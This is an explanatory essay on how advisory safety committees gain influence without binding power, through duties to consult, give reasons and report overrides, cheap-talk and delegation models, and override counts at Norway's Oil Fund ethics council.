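# Binding effect and reporting duties for advisory safety committees

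## What makes a committee's advice binding, and what can stand in for binding force?

An advisory committee gives its opinion on a decision that another person or body, the decision-maker, will make. Drug regulators, ministries, investment funds and technology companies keep such committees for questions of safety or ethics, often because the decision-maker lacks the expertise or has a stake in one answer. The decision-maker may override the advice, which means departing from all or part of it. Organisations differ on whether the decision-maker has to ask for advice at all, and on who must be told about an override.

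A hypothetical company makes home batteries. Its safety committee, five engineers and a fire specialist, learns that two of forty test units overheated. The committee advises the chief executive to delay the 1 March launch by three months. The chief executive blames the test rig and wants to ship. What happens next depends on which of six rules the company has.

### One battery, six rules

| Rule | Who decides | Who learns that the company shipped against advice | When |
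| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duty to consult | Chief executive | Whoever was in the room, if the chief executive asked at all | Perhaps only after a fire |
| Duty to consult | Chief executive, after hearing the committee | The committee | By the launch at the latest |
| Consultation plus written reasons | Chief executive | The committee, and anyone who later opens the file | At the decision; for outsiders, perhaps years later |
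| Consultation plus a report to the board | Chief executive, unless the directors step in | The directors | Before the launch or at the next board meeting, as the rule provides |
| Consultation plus publication | Chief executive | Customers, regulators, insurers, the press | On the day of publication |
| Veto | The committee | Nobody, unless the chief executive breaks the rule and someone notices | No fixed time |

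A duty only to consult is easy to satisfy. Unless the rule also sets a waiting period, the chief executive can ask for advice one day and ship the next morning. A rule that the decision-maker "may" consult adds even less, because the decision-maker was already free to do so.

A duty to give reasons produces a signed memo, which matters mostly if a battery later burns down a house and a court has to establish who knew what. How much the duty constrains the chief executive before then depends on which reasons the rule accepts. Under the US Federal Power Act, the commission that licenses hydropower dams must ask other federal agencies for recommendations. The commission may reject a recommendation only if it finds that following it would conflict with the law, and it must publish that finding. A chief executive under a similar rule couldn't ship the battery just by disagreeing with the committee,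 for example by writing "I think the rig was faulty".

The value of a report to the board depends almost entirely on whether it arrives while directors can still stop the launch. British planning practice includes a similar early report for proposed building near chemical works and major pipelines. The local planning authority decides after taking advice from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for industrial hazards. HSE advises against permission in fewer than 300 of about 3,000 consultations a year. An authority in England or Wales that intends to grant permission against HSE's advice should first give HSE 21 days to consider the matter, and in that time HSE can ask ministers to take over the case. In Scotland, the authority has to notify ministers, who then ask for HSE's view.

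HSE makes that request only in cases of "exceptional concern". Normally it considers its job done once it is satisfied that the authority understood the advice and weighed it carefully. The 21 days therefore serve mainly to check the authority's understanding, with the option of going to a higher decision-maker. HSE defends its purely advisory role by arguing that safety cannot be separated from the other matters a planner must weigh. The battery company's chief executive could give a similar reason for weighing safety advice against cash flow.

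### Binding on whom?

A binding decision is one that the organisation must carry out. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) define binding decisions as legally enforceable ones, and few committees can make decisions that meet that test. A committee that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions binding. If the company refuses to comply, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, so a company willing to pay can still release its product. For a committee inside the company, they think legally binding decisions are very difficult, if not impossible, to arrange.

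The battery committee's veto is therefore weaker than it sounds. The rule binds the chief executive because the directors can dismiss one who ignores it, but it doesn't bind the directors, who wrote it and can repeal it at their next meeting. A veto may also be open to override. Schuett and colleagues suggest a contract that would let the directors override the committee by the same majority the committee reached. Overriding a five-to-one committee vote would then require five-sixths of the directors.

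When the European Commission drafts the detailed measures that carry out EU laws, committees of member-state representatives (not safety experts) vote on the drafts. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes two procedures. Under the advisory procedure, the Commission has to give the committee's view "utmost account" but remains legally free to depart from it. In the examination procedure, a negative opinion blocks the measure. The Commission can then amend the draft and try again, or take the original to an appeal committee, whose negative vote it cannot override.

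Whether a committee's advice is binding doesn't determine whether the public learns of it. A committee can hold a veto and leave no public record of what it stopped or let through, or have no power and publish all its advice. Decisions can also become more visible while the final say stays with the same person, as happened in May 2022 when the terms changed for the British adviser who examines whether ministers have broken their code of conduct. Until then, an adviser who thought an allegation deserved investigation had to raise it confidentially with the Prime Minister, and generally needed consent to go further. The new terms let the adviser start an inquiry. The Prime Minister could still stop one, but the adviser could now generally publish the reasons for the refusal, according to the annual report of the Independent Adviser on Ministers' Interests (2022).

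### Making a departure expensive

If the law cannot compel a company to follow a committee's advice, other pressures may make it reluctant to ignore that advice. Schuett and colleagues list several. The committee can publish its decision and hope for an outcry, and its members can resign or threaten to. Employees can threaten to leave, which is serious for a company short of talent, and shareholders can campaign.

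All of these work only if somebody knows about the override. Staff won't walk out over a warning they never heard of, and a member who resigns "for personal reasons" gives outsiders nothing to act on. A reporting duty (a rule that someone must disclose any departure from the committee's advice to a named audience) is therefore more than an alternative to binding force, because the informal substitutes mostly depend on it. Resignation is also limited because each member can use it only once, and the company then picks the successor. How serious these consequences must be before a decision-maker changes course is a question about incentives.

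Advice that isn't formally binding can still have force if courts can penalise those who disregard it or overturn their decisions. Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife agencies so that their projects don't jeopardise protected species. The agency behind the project still decides, but if it disregards the wildlife agency's opinion, it risks civil and criminal penalties, and a judge may throw out its decision as arbitrary. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted that such an opinion is advisory in theory but found that it has a "powerful coercive effect" in practice. It may constrain a project manager almost as much as a veto would.

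### Counting overrides

The override rate and the notice rate help in comparing rules like these. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of pieces of advice that received a decision. The notice rate is the share of overrides that a specified audience, such as the board, a regulator or the public, learns about. The rate has to specify the audience because all the directors can know about an override that nobody else knows about.

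English flood planning gives rough values for how often advice is overridden and how often the adviser learns of it. The Environment Agency objects to building proposals on grounds of flood risk, and local planning authorities decide. The Environment Agency's *How to use the list of planning objections*, updated in September 2025, reports that over 96% of applications were decided in line with its flood advice in the nine years to March 2025. The override rate was therefore below 4%, though 2,950 homes still received permission against the advice. The agency has recorded the outcome of only about 68% of the applications, a sample it considers broadly representative. If it is, the override rate is reliable, but the agency has learnt of only about two-thirds of the overrides. Anyone could look up the missing decisions on the local authorities' websites, one at a time.

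A low override rate can also mislead even when every figure in it is correct. Suppose the battery company takes 100 risky decisions in a year. The chief executive brings 60 of them to the safety committee. The company bypasses the committee on the other 40, deciding without asking it or before it has answered. On 20 of the 60, the committee expects the chief executive to reject its real view, so it softens its advice to get it accepted. The chief executive overrules the committee on 6.

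The recorded override rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, so the company can truthfully say that it follows safety advice nine times in ten. Yet in as many as 66 of the 100 decisions (40 + 20 + 6), the committee's real view did not determine the outcome.

The 66 is an upper bound. The committee might have approved all 40 decisions it never saw, and the 6 overrides might all have been of advice it had already softened, which would make the number 20. The true number is between 20 and 66, and the 10% rate doesn't narrow that range. A list of all the decisions that should have gone to the committee, together with the committee's first drafts, would narrow it, but companies have little reason to publish either.

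Changes in the number of overrides over time are just as hard to interpret. If the directors start to demand a report on every override and the count falls from 6 to 3, the chief executive may be listening more, or the committee may have softened three more opinions to avoid causing trouble.

The override rate can also understate a committee's influence. A chief executive who respects the committee will drop the worst plans before they reach it, and the low override rate then reflects real influence. A committee that asks for six months in the hope of getting three will be overridden even when it gets the three months it wanted.

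The effect of a veto is also hard to judge from voting records. In 2024 the Commission's agriculture committees, which work mainly under the examination procedure, delivered 84 positive opinions and no negative ones, and two votes produced no majority either way. That record could equally well mean that the Commission adjusts its drafts until they can pass or that the committees are agreeable.

### Departures that leave no override

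The nearest survey evidence on softening and bypass comes from internal auditors, employees who check a company's controls and report what they find. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* describes Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller's survey of about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Nearly 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said they had been directed to stay out of high-risk areas. The figure was lower in a larger survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that 23% had been told to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. These are shares of people who had ever met such pressure. They don't show how many findings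 changed or how many auditors gave in, so they can't be used in the battery example, but they make it hard to assume that no opinions are softened.

Instead of softening advice, an adviser may give none. In 2022 Lord Geidt, then the adviser on ministers' conduct, had to consider whether the Prime Minister had broken the ministerial code by incurring a police fine. He wrote that he had tried to avoid giving advice on the point, because a Prime Minister who saw no case to answer would be bound to reject it, and the adviser would then have to resign. His predecessor, Sir Alex Allan, had resigned in November 2020 when the Prime Minister decided a case against his advice. Geidt did repeatedly urge the Prime Minister's officials to have him account for himself in public, but he did not. A count of rejected formal advice would miss this episode, which is on record because Geidt described it in his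 annual report. The office has since changed. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), as the post is now called, can open inquiries at his own discretion, and in November 2025 he and the Prime Minister of the day exchanged letters, since published, about the Prime Minister's own conduct.

Axon, which makes tasers, is the clearest documented case of a technology company bypassing its advisory board. In 2022 it announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board for policing technology, and nine of the eleven members resigned. According to their public statement, a majority of the board had voted a few weeks before the announcement to advise against even a narrow pilot of taser-equipped drones. But a register that matches each decision to the advice given on it would show no override, because Axon had not asked for advice on the school plan.

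Partial compliance makes overrides harder to count in a different way. If the battery committee asks for a three-month delay and a new vent, and the chief executive delays three weeks and keeps the old vent, that is an override by the definition above. But the person filling in the register may well write "advice followed, with adjustments". The override rate also depends on what is counted. If each of the 60 opinions contains five recommendations and the chief executive drops one every time, the rate is 20% by recommendation, 100% by opinion, and zero if the company counts only outright refusals.

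When a committee advises action, a chief executive can avoid following the advice by delaying, without formally overriding it. Suppose the committee recommends a recall and the chief executive orders one study after another. The batteries stay in people's homes, but there is no override to record because the chief executive hasn't made a decision. If the chief executive had left four of the six refusals formally undecided, the recorded override rate would have dropped from 10% to 2 in 56, under 4%.

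A company can also influence advice by controlling who sits on the committee. It can disband an internal committee whenever it likes, but Schuett and colleagues argue that it should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. If it can, it may replace the two engineers who disagree most firmly, and the next year's advice will agree with the chief executive without anyone having to soften it. Axon announced a new advisory council later in 2022, with a remit to comment on a limited number of products, and any count of how often the company overrides its advisers restarts with that council.

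## Why would anyone follow advice they are free to ignore?

A battery company's chief executive who only has to consult the safety committee still has two reasons to follow its advice. The committee may know more about batteries, and overriding it may cause trouble if word gets out. A duty to report overrides increases the fear of trouble. It can also change the advice, because people write differently when they expect a wider audience.

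### The price of an override

A chief executive who overrides the committee gets some gain, g, such as the sales from an earlier launch, but suffers a loss, c, if the board or the public finds out. The probability that they find out is p, which over many decisions is the notice rate. The average loss from an override is therefore pc, and a chief executive who weighs nothing else overrides when g > pc.

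Suppose that a chief executive's gain from overriding the committee is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and that the loss if the override comes to light is 8. If one override in ten comes to light, the expected loss is 0.8, and the gain exceeds it in 92 cases out of 100. If a reporting duty brings nine in ten to light, the expected loss rises to 7.2, and the chief executive overrides the committee in only 28 cases out of 100.

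Overrides fell by 70%, from 92 to 28, but the audience hears of more of them. Before the reporting duty it heard of about 9 (a tenth of 92), and afterwards it hears of about 25 (nine-tenths of 28). A journalist who counted those would report that overrides had nearly tripled.

| Probability that the audience notices an override | Overrides per 100 pieces of advice | Overrides the audience hears of |
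| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 92 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 72 | 25 |
| 0.625 | 50 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

The visible count rises until p reaches 0.625 and then falls, so a count of 25 could mean 72 overrides or 28. Even with perfect disclosure the count only falls to 20, which is still above 9, because the chief executive considers that many overrides worthwhile even when all of them are reported. Anyone who judges a new reporting duty by the visible count will probably think it has failed. To judge it correctly, they need a separate estimate of p. An auditor could get one by drawing decisions at random, comparing them with the committee's advice, and checking what share of the overrides the company had reported. Dividing the visible count by that share gives the true count.

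How much a reporting duty changes behaviour depends on c. If the audience barely minds and c is 1, the same jump in p cuts overrides only from 99 to 91, while the number the audience hears about rises from 10 to 82. Reporting overrides to an indifferent board therefore keeps it informed but does little to prevent them. The cost may also shrink with use, since the tenth report of a year is unlikely to cause as much stir as the first.

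The overrides may not have been mistakes, since the chief executive may be right that the test rig was faulty. Suppose the audience can tell good reasons from bad ones, and the penalty for an override is 8 if the reasons are bad and 2 if they are good. With p at 0.1, the chief executive overrides almost as often for bad reasons (92 cases out of 100) as for good ones (98). With p at 0.9, those numbers fall to 28 and 82, so the duty mostly removes overrides that the company is better off without. If the audience can't tell the reasons apart, it punishes both kinds of override equally, and both fall to 28. This is a good argument for requiring the decision-maker to disclose the reasons along with the override.

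The chief executive can also avoid a reported override by getting the committee to soften its advice. If the gain is below pc, the chief executive would otherwise have complied, so softened advice is worth the whole gain. If the gain is above pc, softened advice avoids a loss of pc. With the numbers above, it is worth 0.77 on average when p is 0.1 and 4.6 when p is 0.9. The duty that cuts overrides by 70% thus makes softened advice six times as valuable to the chief executive. If the committee gave way in half of the 72 cases where the chief executive would otherwise have complied, the chief executive would get the preferred outcome in 64 cases out of 100, and the register would show 28 overrides.

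### Approving what one doesn't understand

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why bosses accept their subordinates' proposals. It separates formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one. The boss may investigate too. A boss who learns what the projects are worth picks the one they prefer. A boss who learns nothing approves the recommendation because a blind choice could land on a bad project, not because of any fear of consequences. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

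Suppose the chief executive learns enough to form an independent view one time in five, and that the chief executive and the committee would prefer the same course in half of all cases. The chief executive overrides the committee only when informed and in disagreement, which is 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5). In another 40% of cases (0.8 × 0.5), the chief executive approves advice that a better-informed chief executive would have rejected. To outsiders, the low override rate looks like respect for the committee, but it is largely the result of the chief executive knowing too little to disagree.

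Anything that keeps the boss uninformed therefore adds to the committee's real authority. Among the causes, Aghion and Tirole list an overloaded boss, an urgent decision, a boss with a reputation for not interfering in small matters, and a group of bosses who must all agree before they intervene. So a company can change how often its boss overrides the committee without changing its rules. If the chief executive hires a battery engineer as a personal adviser, overrides will probably become more common, and that could be an improvement.

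The prospect of an override also affects how hard the committee works. In the model, the subordinate benefits fully from effort only when the boss doesn't know enough to choose alone. If the boss is informed one time in five, each extra bit of effort brings the subordinate four-fifths of the benefit it would bring without interference. That share falls to one-fifth if the boss is informed four times in five.

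A subordinate who disagrees with the boss may also withhold information that would help the boss investigate. Suppose the committee has a 90% chance of working out its own preferred answer, but expects to get only half of what it wants when an informed chief executive decides. It then does better if the chief executive stays uninformed, so it has a reason to send its recommendation without the raw test data. A committee with the formal right to decide would not have this reason, since the chief executive could only fill gaps in its knowledge. However, Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides largely agree and sharing information takes effort, a subordinate may share more than an independent decision-maker would.

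They also describe a middle course they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can go ahead without approval and the boss can stop the project later, but loses a lot by doing so. The boss tolerates small disagreements and steps in over large ones, as in the override model. The battery company could copy this by letting the committee's delay take effect at once, so that the chief executive would have to reverse a delay that suppliers and shops already knew about. The chief executive would then lose more by overriding the committee, even without having to report it to anyone.

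### What an adviser with different aims can get across

So far the committee's advice has been a plain recommendation that the chief executive could accept or reject. But safety committees often have different aims from the chief executive, because people blame them for fires and not for lost sales. A chief executive who knows this will also wonder what the advice means.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much an adviser can communicate when the adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't, can say anything without penalty, and cannot prove any of it. Economists call such communication cheap talk. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in one of the paper's proofs, and the theorem still holds.

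Suppose the delay that a fully informed chief executive would consider best for the company is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 months. Only the committee knows this figure, and it always wants a delay one month longer. Exact and honest advice cannot last, because if the chief executive simply accepted the committee's number, a committee whose tests pointed to four months would say five. A chief executive who expected this would subtract a month, the committee would add another, and so on without end.

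Vaguer advice can be credible. Suppose the committee says only "short" or "long", where "short" covers best delays of 0 to 3 months and "long" covers 3 to 10. The chief executive chooses the middle of the reported range, either 1.5 or 6.5 months. When the best delay is exactly 3 months, the committee wants 4, which is 2.5 months from either response, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 3 months it prefers the response to "short", and above 3 months it prefers the response to "long". The committee has no reason to exaggerate, because saying "long" instead of "short" would add five months to the delay.

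The two ranges differ in length, and in general each range is longer than the one before it by four times the adviser's bias. A committee that leans towards delay is therefore most informative when its advice goes against that leaning. When it calls for a long delay, the chief executive learns only that the right delay is between three and ten months.

An adviser with a smaller bias can give more precise advice. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the cut-offs on a scale where the full range of answers has length 1. An adviser can send two distinct messages if the bias is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12, and four if it is below 1/24. For the battery committee, those limits are 2.5 months, about 25 days and about 13 days. If the committee's bias is above 2.5 months, its advice carries no information.

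The usual measure of the harm is the expected squared gap between the chosen delay and the best one. With bias b and n messages, this loss is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. The battery committee has b = 0.1 and n = 2, so the loss is 0.021 + 0.010, or about 0.031. Without any advice, it would be 1/12, or 0.083. The advice therefore removes more than 60% of the loss, even though the committee is known to be biased and the chief executive is free to ignore it. The typical error falls from 2.9 months to 1.8 months.

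That is the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser says nothing useful and the decision-maker doesn't listen. A committee has no reason to write careful memos if the chief executive won't read them, and the chief executive has no reason to read careless ones. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that neither side can escape this alone. A non-binding shareholder vote could fail in the same way. A duty to consult doesn't obviously help, since a company can comply by exchanging memos that no one reads. A duty to answer the committee's points in writing is more likely to work.

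A standing committee advises repeatedly, unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, who speaks only once. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the two sides can punish each other for bad behaviour by communicating more vaguely for a time, and they would not agree to cancel the punishment when it came due. The decision-maker then does better than with no advice, however biased the adviser is, although the benefit shrinks as the bias grows. A biased committee may therefore be worth keeping even when its advice on a single occasion would be worthless.

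### Letting the adviser decide

The chief executive could also hand the decision to the committee. The committee would use everything it knows, but it would always choose a delay one month too long from the chief executive's point of view. The loss would be 0.1², or 0.010, which is a third of the loss from listening.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), written with financial advisers and their clients in mind, compares handing a decision to an adviser with keeping the decision and taking advice. In its model, handing over the decision was better whenever the adviser could communicate anything at all.

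| Extra delay the committee wants | Messages its advice can convey | Loss if the chief executive listens and decides | Loss if the committee decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 months | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 1 month | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 2 months | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 2.7 months | None | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 3 months | None | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The ranking reverses at a bias of about 0.289, or 2.9 months. Between 2.5 and 2.9 months, the committee's advice is useless, but the chief executive would still do better to let the committee decide than to guess. Limiting the committee's power improves the result a little further. With a bias of one month, the best rule lets the committee impose any delay up to nine months, which reduces the loss to 0.0087.

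Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion under more general assumptions. A decision-maker does better by delegating the decision than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's own uncertainty. Dessein also found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who expects a veto has to propose something that will pass, so the proposal leaves out some of what the adviser knows.

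These losses are the chief executive's. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a game theory course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that when the chief executive decides, the committee's loss exceeds the chief executive's by the square of the bias. Customers who want the same caution as the committee would therefore lose 0.041 if the chief executive listened and decided, and nothing if the committee decided. These customers always do better when the committee decides.

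Delegating the decision makes less difference when the choice is yes-or-no. Suppose the company can only ship in March or wait three months. The chief executive wants to wait if the probability of a fault is above 60%, and the committee wants to wait if it is above 40%. Before the tests, all probabilities were equally likely. A recommendation to wait then means a fault probability of 70% on average, so the chief executive follows it, and the result is the same as if the committee had decided. The chief executive would have shipped if told that the estimate was 50%, but the recommendation doesn't reveal the estimate. *Optimally Biased Expertise* makes the general point that a small disagreement doesn't justify an override when there are only a few options, but any disagreement does when the choice is continuous, such as the length of a delay.

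The committee loses this influence if it is too cautious. If it recommends waiting whenever the probability of a fault is above 10%, the average probability when it objects is only 55%, so the chief executive ships every time. The committee would do better to object only above 25%, which would raise the average to 62.5%. But the chief executive would have to trust the committee to keep to that standard, and the committee would be tempted to object at lower probabilities.

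Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, raise a different objection to giving experts the power to decide. In their model, the expert chooses what to investigate. An expert who also makes the decision learns only what serves the expert's own aims, while one who has to persuade a decision-maker may look for information that both can use, since the decision-maker discounts the rest. A committee with a veto could spend all its time on fire tests, but one that has to convince the chief executive might also find out how much of the launch a cheaper vent would save.

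A chief executive will also find it hard to give up a decision permanently. When the committee orders a delay of five months, the chief executive can infer that four would be best and will want to change the order. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top and any delegation is informal. The battery committee's repealable veto is an example of such delegation.

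The override model suggests how informal delegation could hold. The chief executive gains 0.01 from cutting the committee's extra month, and leaves the order alone if the expected loss from an override, in the same units, is larger. The committee can then name exactly the delay it wants, and the company gets the result of a binding decision without making one. The loss needed to deter an override grows with the square of the bias, so it is four times as large for a committee that wants two extra months. This is the best theoretical case for a reporting duty, which can leave overrides possible as long as it makes the chief executive expect to lose more than they gain from one.

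### What publicity does to the advice

That argument depends on the committee giving the same advice when more people can see it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) studies an expert who wants to look competent and whose advice changes with what the employer can observe. In this model, the employer always gains from seeing whether things turned out well, but seeing what the expert did can make the expert perform worse.

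In a version of Prat's numerical example adapted to the battery company, half of all new designs have a dangerous fault and half of all safety committees are able. An able committee always recognises a fault, but when there is none, its tests are right only half the time. A poor committee is right half the time whether or not there is a fault. The committee doesn't know which kind it is.

Suppose the directors see the advice and later learn whether the design was faulty. If a committee warned of a real fault, they judge it able with probability 2/3. That probability stays at 1/2 if the committee warned of a fault that wasn't there or correctly gave the all-clear. But a committee that cleared a faulty design must be a poor one, since an able committee would have seen the fault. Warning is never worse for a committee's reputation than giving the all-clear, and is sometimes better, so every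 committee warns every time, whatever its tests show. It is right half the time, and the directors learn nothing about its ability.

If the directors see only whether the committee was right, the committee does best by following its tests. It is then right 5/8 of the time, and the directors also learn something about the committee.

Which way advisers conform depends on what an able adviser is likely to find. In this example publicity produces too many warnings, but it would produce too much reassurance if able committees were mainly good at recognising safe designs. The effect disappears if the imbalance is small enough. When an able committee raises a false alarm on no more than a quarter of the sound designs, publicity does not stop committees from advising honestly. Prat's expert both judges and decides, so the result applies to an advisory committee only to the extent that someone acts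 on its advice.

The chief executive has a reputation to protect too. If the directors forgive a chief executive who fails after following the committee's advice but punish one who fails after rejecting it, the chief executive has a reason to comply even when there is good evidence that the committee is wrong. If overrides fall for this reason, decisions get worse.

As evidence for the model, Prat cites a study from the early 1990s in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely and discussed strategy with their managers. The result fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar intuition in 1974, when it wrote that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

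More than thirty countries with open-government rules allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress, and Sweden releases internal recommendations only once the government has carried out the decision. Prat's model supports waiting, because advice is safer to publish when readers can also see the outcome. But a report that arrives after a launch can't stop it. A company could address both concerns by telling the directors of an override at once and publishing the committee's memo a year or two later. The directors would still see the advice early, so the committee would still have some reason to write for them.

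Publication also brings in readers who take advice literally. Ottaviani considers an adviser who can't tell these readers from the ones who correct for bias. The adviser exaggerates by an amount equal to the bias divided by the share of literal readers. If half the battery committee's readers are literal, it adds two months to the best delay instead of one. If only a tenth are, it adds ten. Readers who know this can subtract the exaggeration and learn the exact truth, which they couldn't do when every reader corrected for bias, but the literal readers are misled. A chief executive might learn more from a published warning than from a private one, while customers who believed every word became more alarmed than even the committee thought they should be.

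Other published information can affect advice. In Jain and Roy's main illustration, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much factory capacity to build, and a public study forecasts demand. Good news about demand makes the manager want to expand more than headquarters does, so headquarters trusts the manager's account of local conditions less. In one numerical example with a fully revealing study, the manager can draw five distinctions after weak-demand news and none after strong-demand news. If the study is deliberately blurred, the manager can draw four after one report and two after the other, and headquarters is better off. Headquarters can get the better advice without a worse forecast if it keeps the detailed data private and publishes only a coarse summary.

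Something similar could happen at the battery company if it forecast record sales. The chief executive would become keener to ship, while the committee's view of the fire risk stayed the same. Their greater disagreement would make the committee's warnings less informative just when the company was about to sell the most batteries.

### How people use advice in experiments

The decision-makers in all these models weigh advice correctly, but real people tend to give it too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this tendency egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, which reported three studies of how people use advice and how advisers gain a reputation. *Seeking advice*, a later journal article, describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgments. Averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's usually works best, but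 people do it only some of the time.

In a typical experiment, reported in *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004), participants gave an initial opinion, received advice, and then gave a final answer. The distance they moved towards the advice showed how much weight they had put on it, and they tended to favour their own opinion.

Adding advisers doesn't help as much as it should. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe earlier work in which people gave roughly the same total weight to others' opinions whether they received two, four or eight.

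A rough calculation, assuming everyone's errors are independent and equally large, shows how much accuracy people can lose by underweighting advice. With one adviser, weighting both opinions equally halves the expected squared error, while giving the adviser only 20% of the weight cuts it by 32%. With eight advisers, weighting all nine opinions equally cuts the error by 89%, while giving the advisers only 20% between them cuts it by about 35%. Members of a real committee share training and data, so they often make the same mistakes and the loss is smaller. Still, a company that adds members to its safety committee shouldn't expect the chief executive to listen more.

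Whether discounting advice is a mistake depends on how good the adviser is. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, notes that many experiments use expert advisers, who are more accurate on average. In those experiments, even participants who give the advice the same weight as their own opinion give it too little. A companion chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that their caution makes sense outside the laboratory, where people who trust too easily can come to serious harm. A chief executive has reason for caution too, since some advisers want a larger budget or an excuse in case something goes wrong.

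People also react to bias they know about. Chung and Harbaugh tested a game in which an expert, such as a salesperson, recommends one of two products and the customer may also buy nothing. When customers knew that the expert earned more from one product, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and were more likely to buy nothing, roughly as cheap-talk theory predicts. A safety committee known to favour delay should therefore expect the chief executive to discount its calls for delay, even when the tests fully support them.

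Participants in a calorie experiment give an estimate, receive another number as advice, and have no career at stake. A chief executive deciding on a product launch usually has a plan already, has told investors about it, and hears the advice from people whose jobs may depend on how it is received. Those differences could make executives discount advice more than the participants do. But executives may also face a lawsuit after ignoring a warning, which could make them discount it less. The experiments are good evidence that people underuse advice when nothing forces them to take it seriously, though they can't be used to estimate how often executives override it.

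One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but often don't know the adviser's. If that is the main cause, the chief executive should hear from the committee before settling on a launch date, and should get the test results along with the recommendation. If the duty to consult can be met the day before launch, the company can wait to hear from the committee until the chief executive's own reasons are at their strongest.

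## How often did Norway's central bank depart from its ethics council?

Norway saves its oil and gas income in the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund. The central bank, Norges Bank, runs the fund, which is worth about $2.3 trillion, owns shares in more than 7,000 companies and pays for a quarter of the country's public spending. From 2004 to 2025 an independent body, the Council on Ethics, recommended which companies the fund should avoid. The Finance Ministry decided whether to follow that advice until the Bank took over the decision in 2015.

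Under the Bank, the Council published each recommendation at the same time as the Bank published its decision. Anyone could compare the two and count the overrides until parliament stopped the procedure in November 2025.

### How a company left the fund

The Council first searched the fund's holdings for companies that might breach its ethical guidelines. Some criteria concerned products, such as tobacco, recreational cannabis and nuclear weapons. Others concerned conduct, such as severe environmental damage, human rights abuses, corruption, and contributing to violations in war.

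The Council then investigated the company and had to give it an early chance to respond. If the company faced exclusion or observation over its conduct, it also received a draft of the recommendation to comment on. The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said in Dagsavisen's *Etikkråd-sjefen* in August 2025 that the work on one company could take more than a year.

The Council could recommend exclusion or observation. Exclusion meant that the fund would sell its shares in the company and not reinvest. Under observation, the fund kept its shares while the Council monitored the company, normally for four years.

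The Bank's executive board made the decision. Besides excluding a company or placing it under observation, the board could choose engagement, in which the fund keeps its shares and uses its votes and access to management to press for change. Under the guidelines, the Bank had to consider engagement before choosing either of the other options, but the Council could not recommend it.

The Council on Ethics' advice became public only after the Bank had decided and, for an exclusion, after the fund had sold its holdings. The Council's *Observation and exclusion of companies* gives the dates for 2025, when the gap between advice and publication ran from under eight weeks for the machinery maker Caterpillar to almost seven months for RLX, a Chinese e-cigarette company. Until publication, outsiders didn't know the Council had given advice, so they couldn't press the Bank to accept it. Publication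 could influence the decision only if the Bank anticipated the reaction.

### Seventeen overrides in 121 decisions

The Council on Ethics, in *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, adds up eleven years of the Bank's decisions.

| What the Council recommended | What the Bank did | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion | Excluded the company | 88 |
| Observation | Observed the company | 16 |
| Exclusion | Observed the company | 7 |
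| Exclusion or observation | Engaged with the company | 10 |

The last two rows are overrides. They total 17 out of 121, or 14%, about one and a half a year. All 17 were partial overrides, in which the Bank took some action on the company but less than the Council wanted. The Council mentions no case in which the Bank took no action. Any such cases would be missing from both totals.

English planners override flood advice less than 4% of the time, with much less publicity for each override. The difference is not evidence that publicity encourages overrides, since a flood objection to a housing plan has little in common with a call to sell a mining company. The Norwegian figures also include no period without publication for comparison, because the Bank published its decisions throughout. They do show that a decision-maker may still override one recommendation in seven when it knows that every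 override will become public.

The 14% depends on several choices about what to count. Two of the companies under observation were later excluded, so they may appear in both the 23 observations and the 88 exclusions. Removing them from the total hardly changes the rate. But if the Council had recommended excluding both from the start, the Bank eventually followed its advice, leaving 15 lasting overrides out of 119, or 13%.

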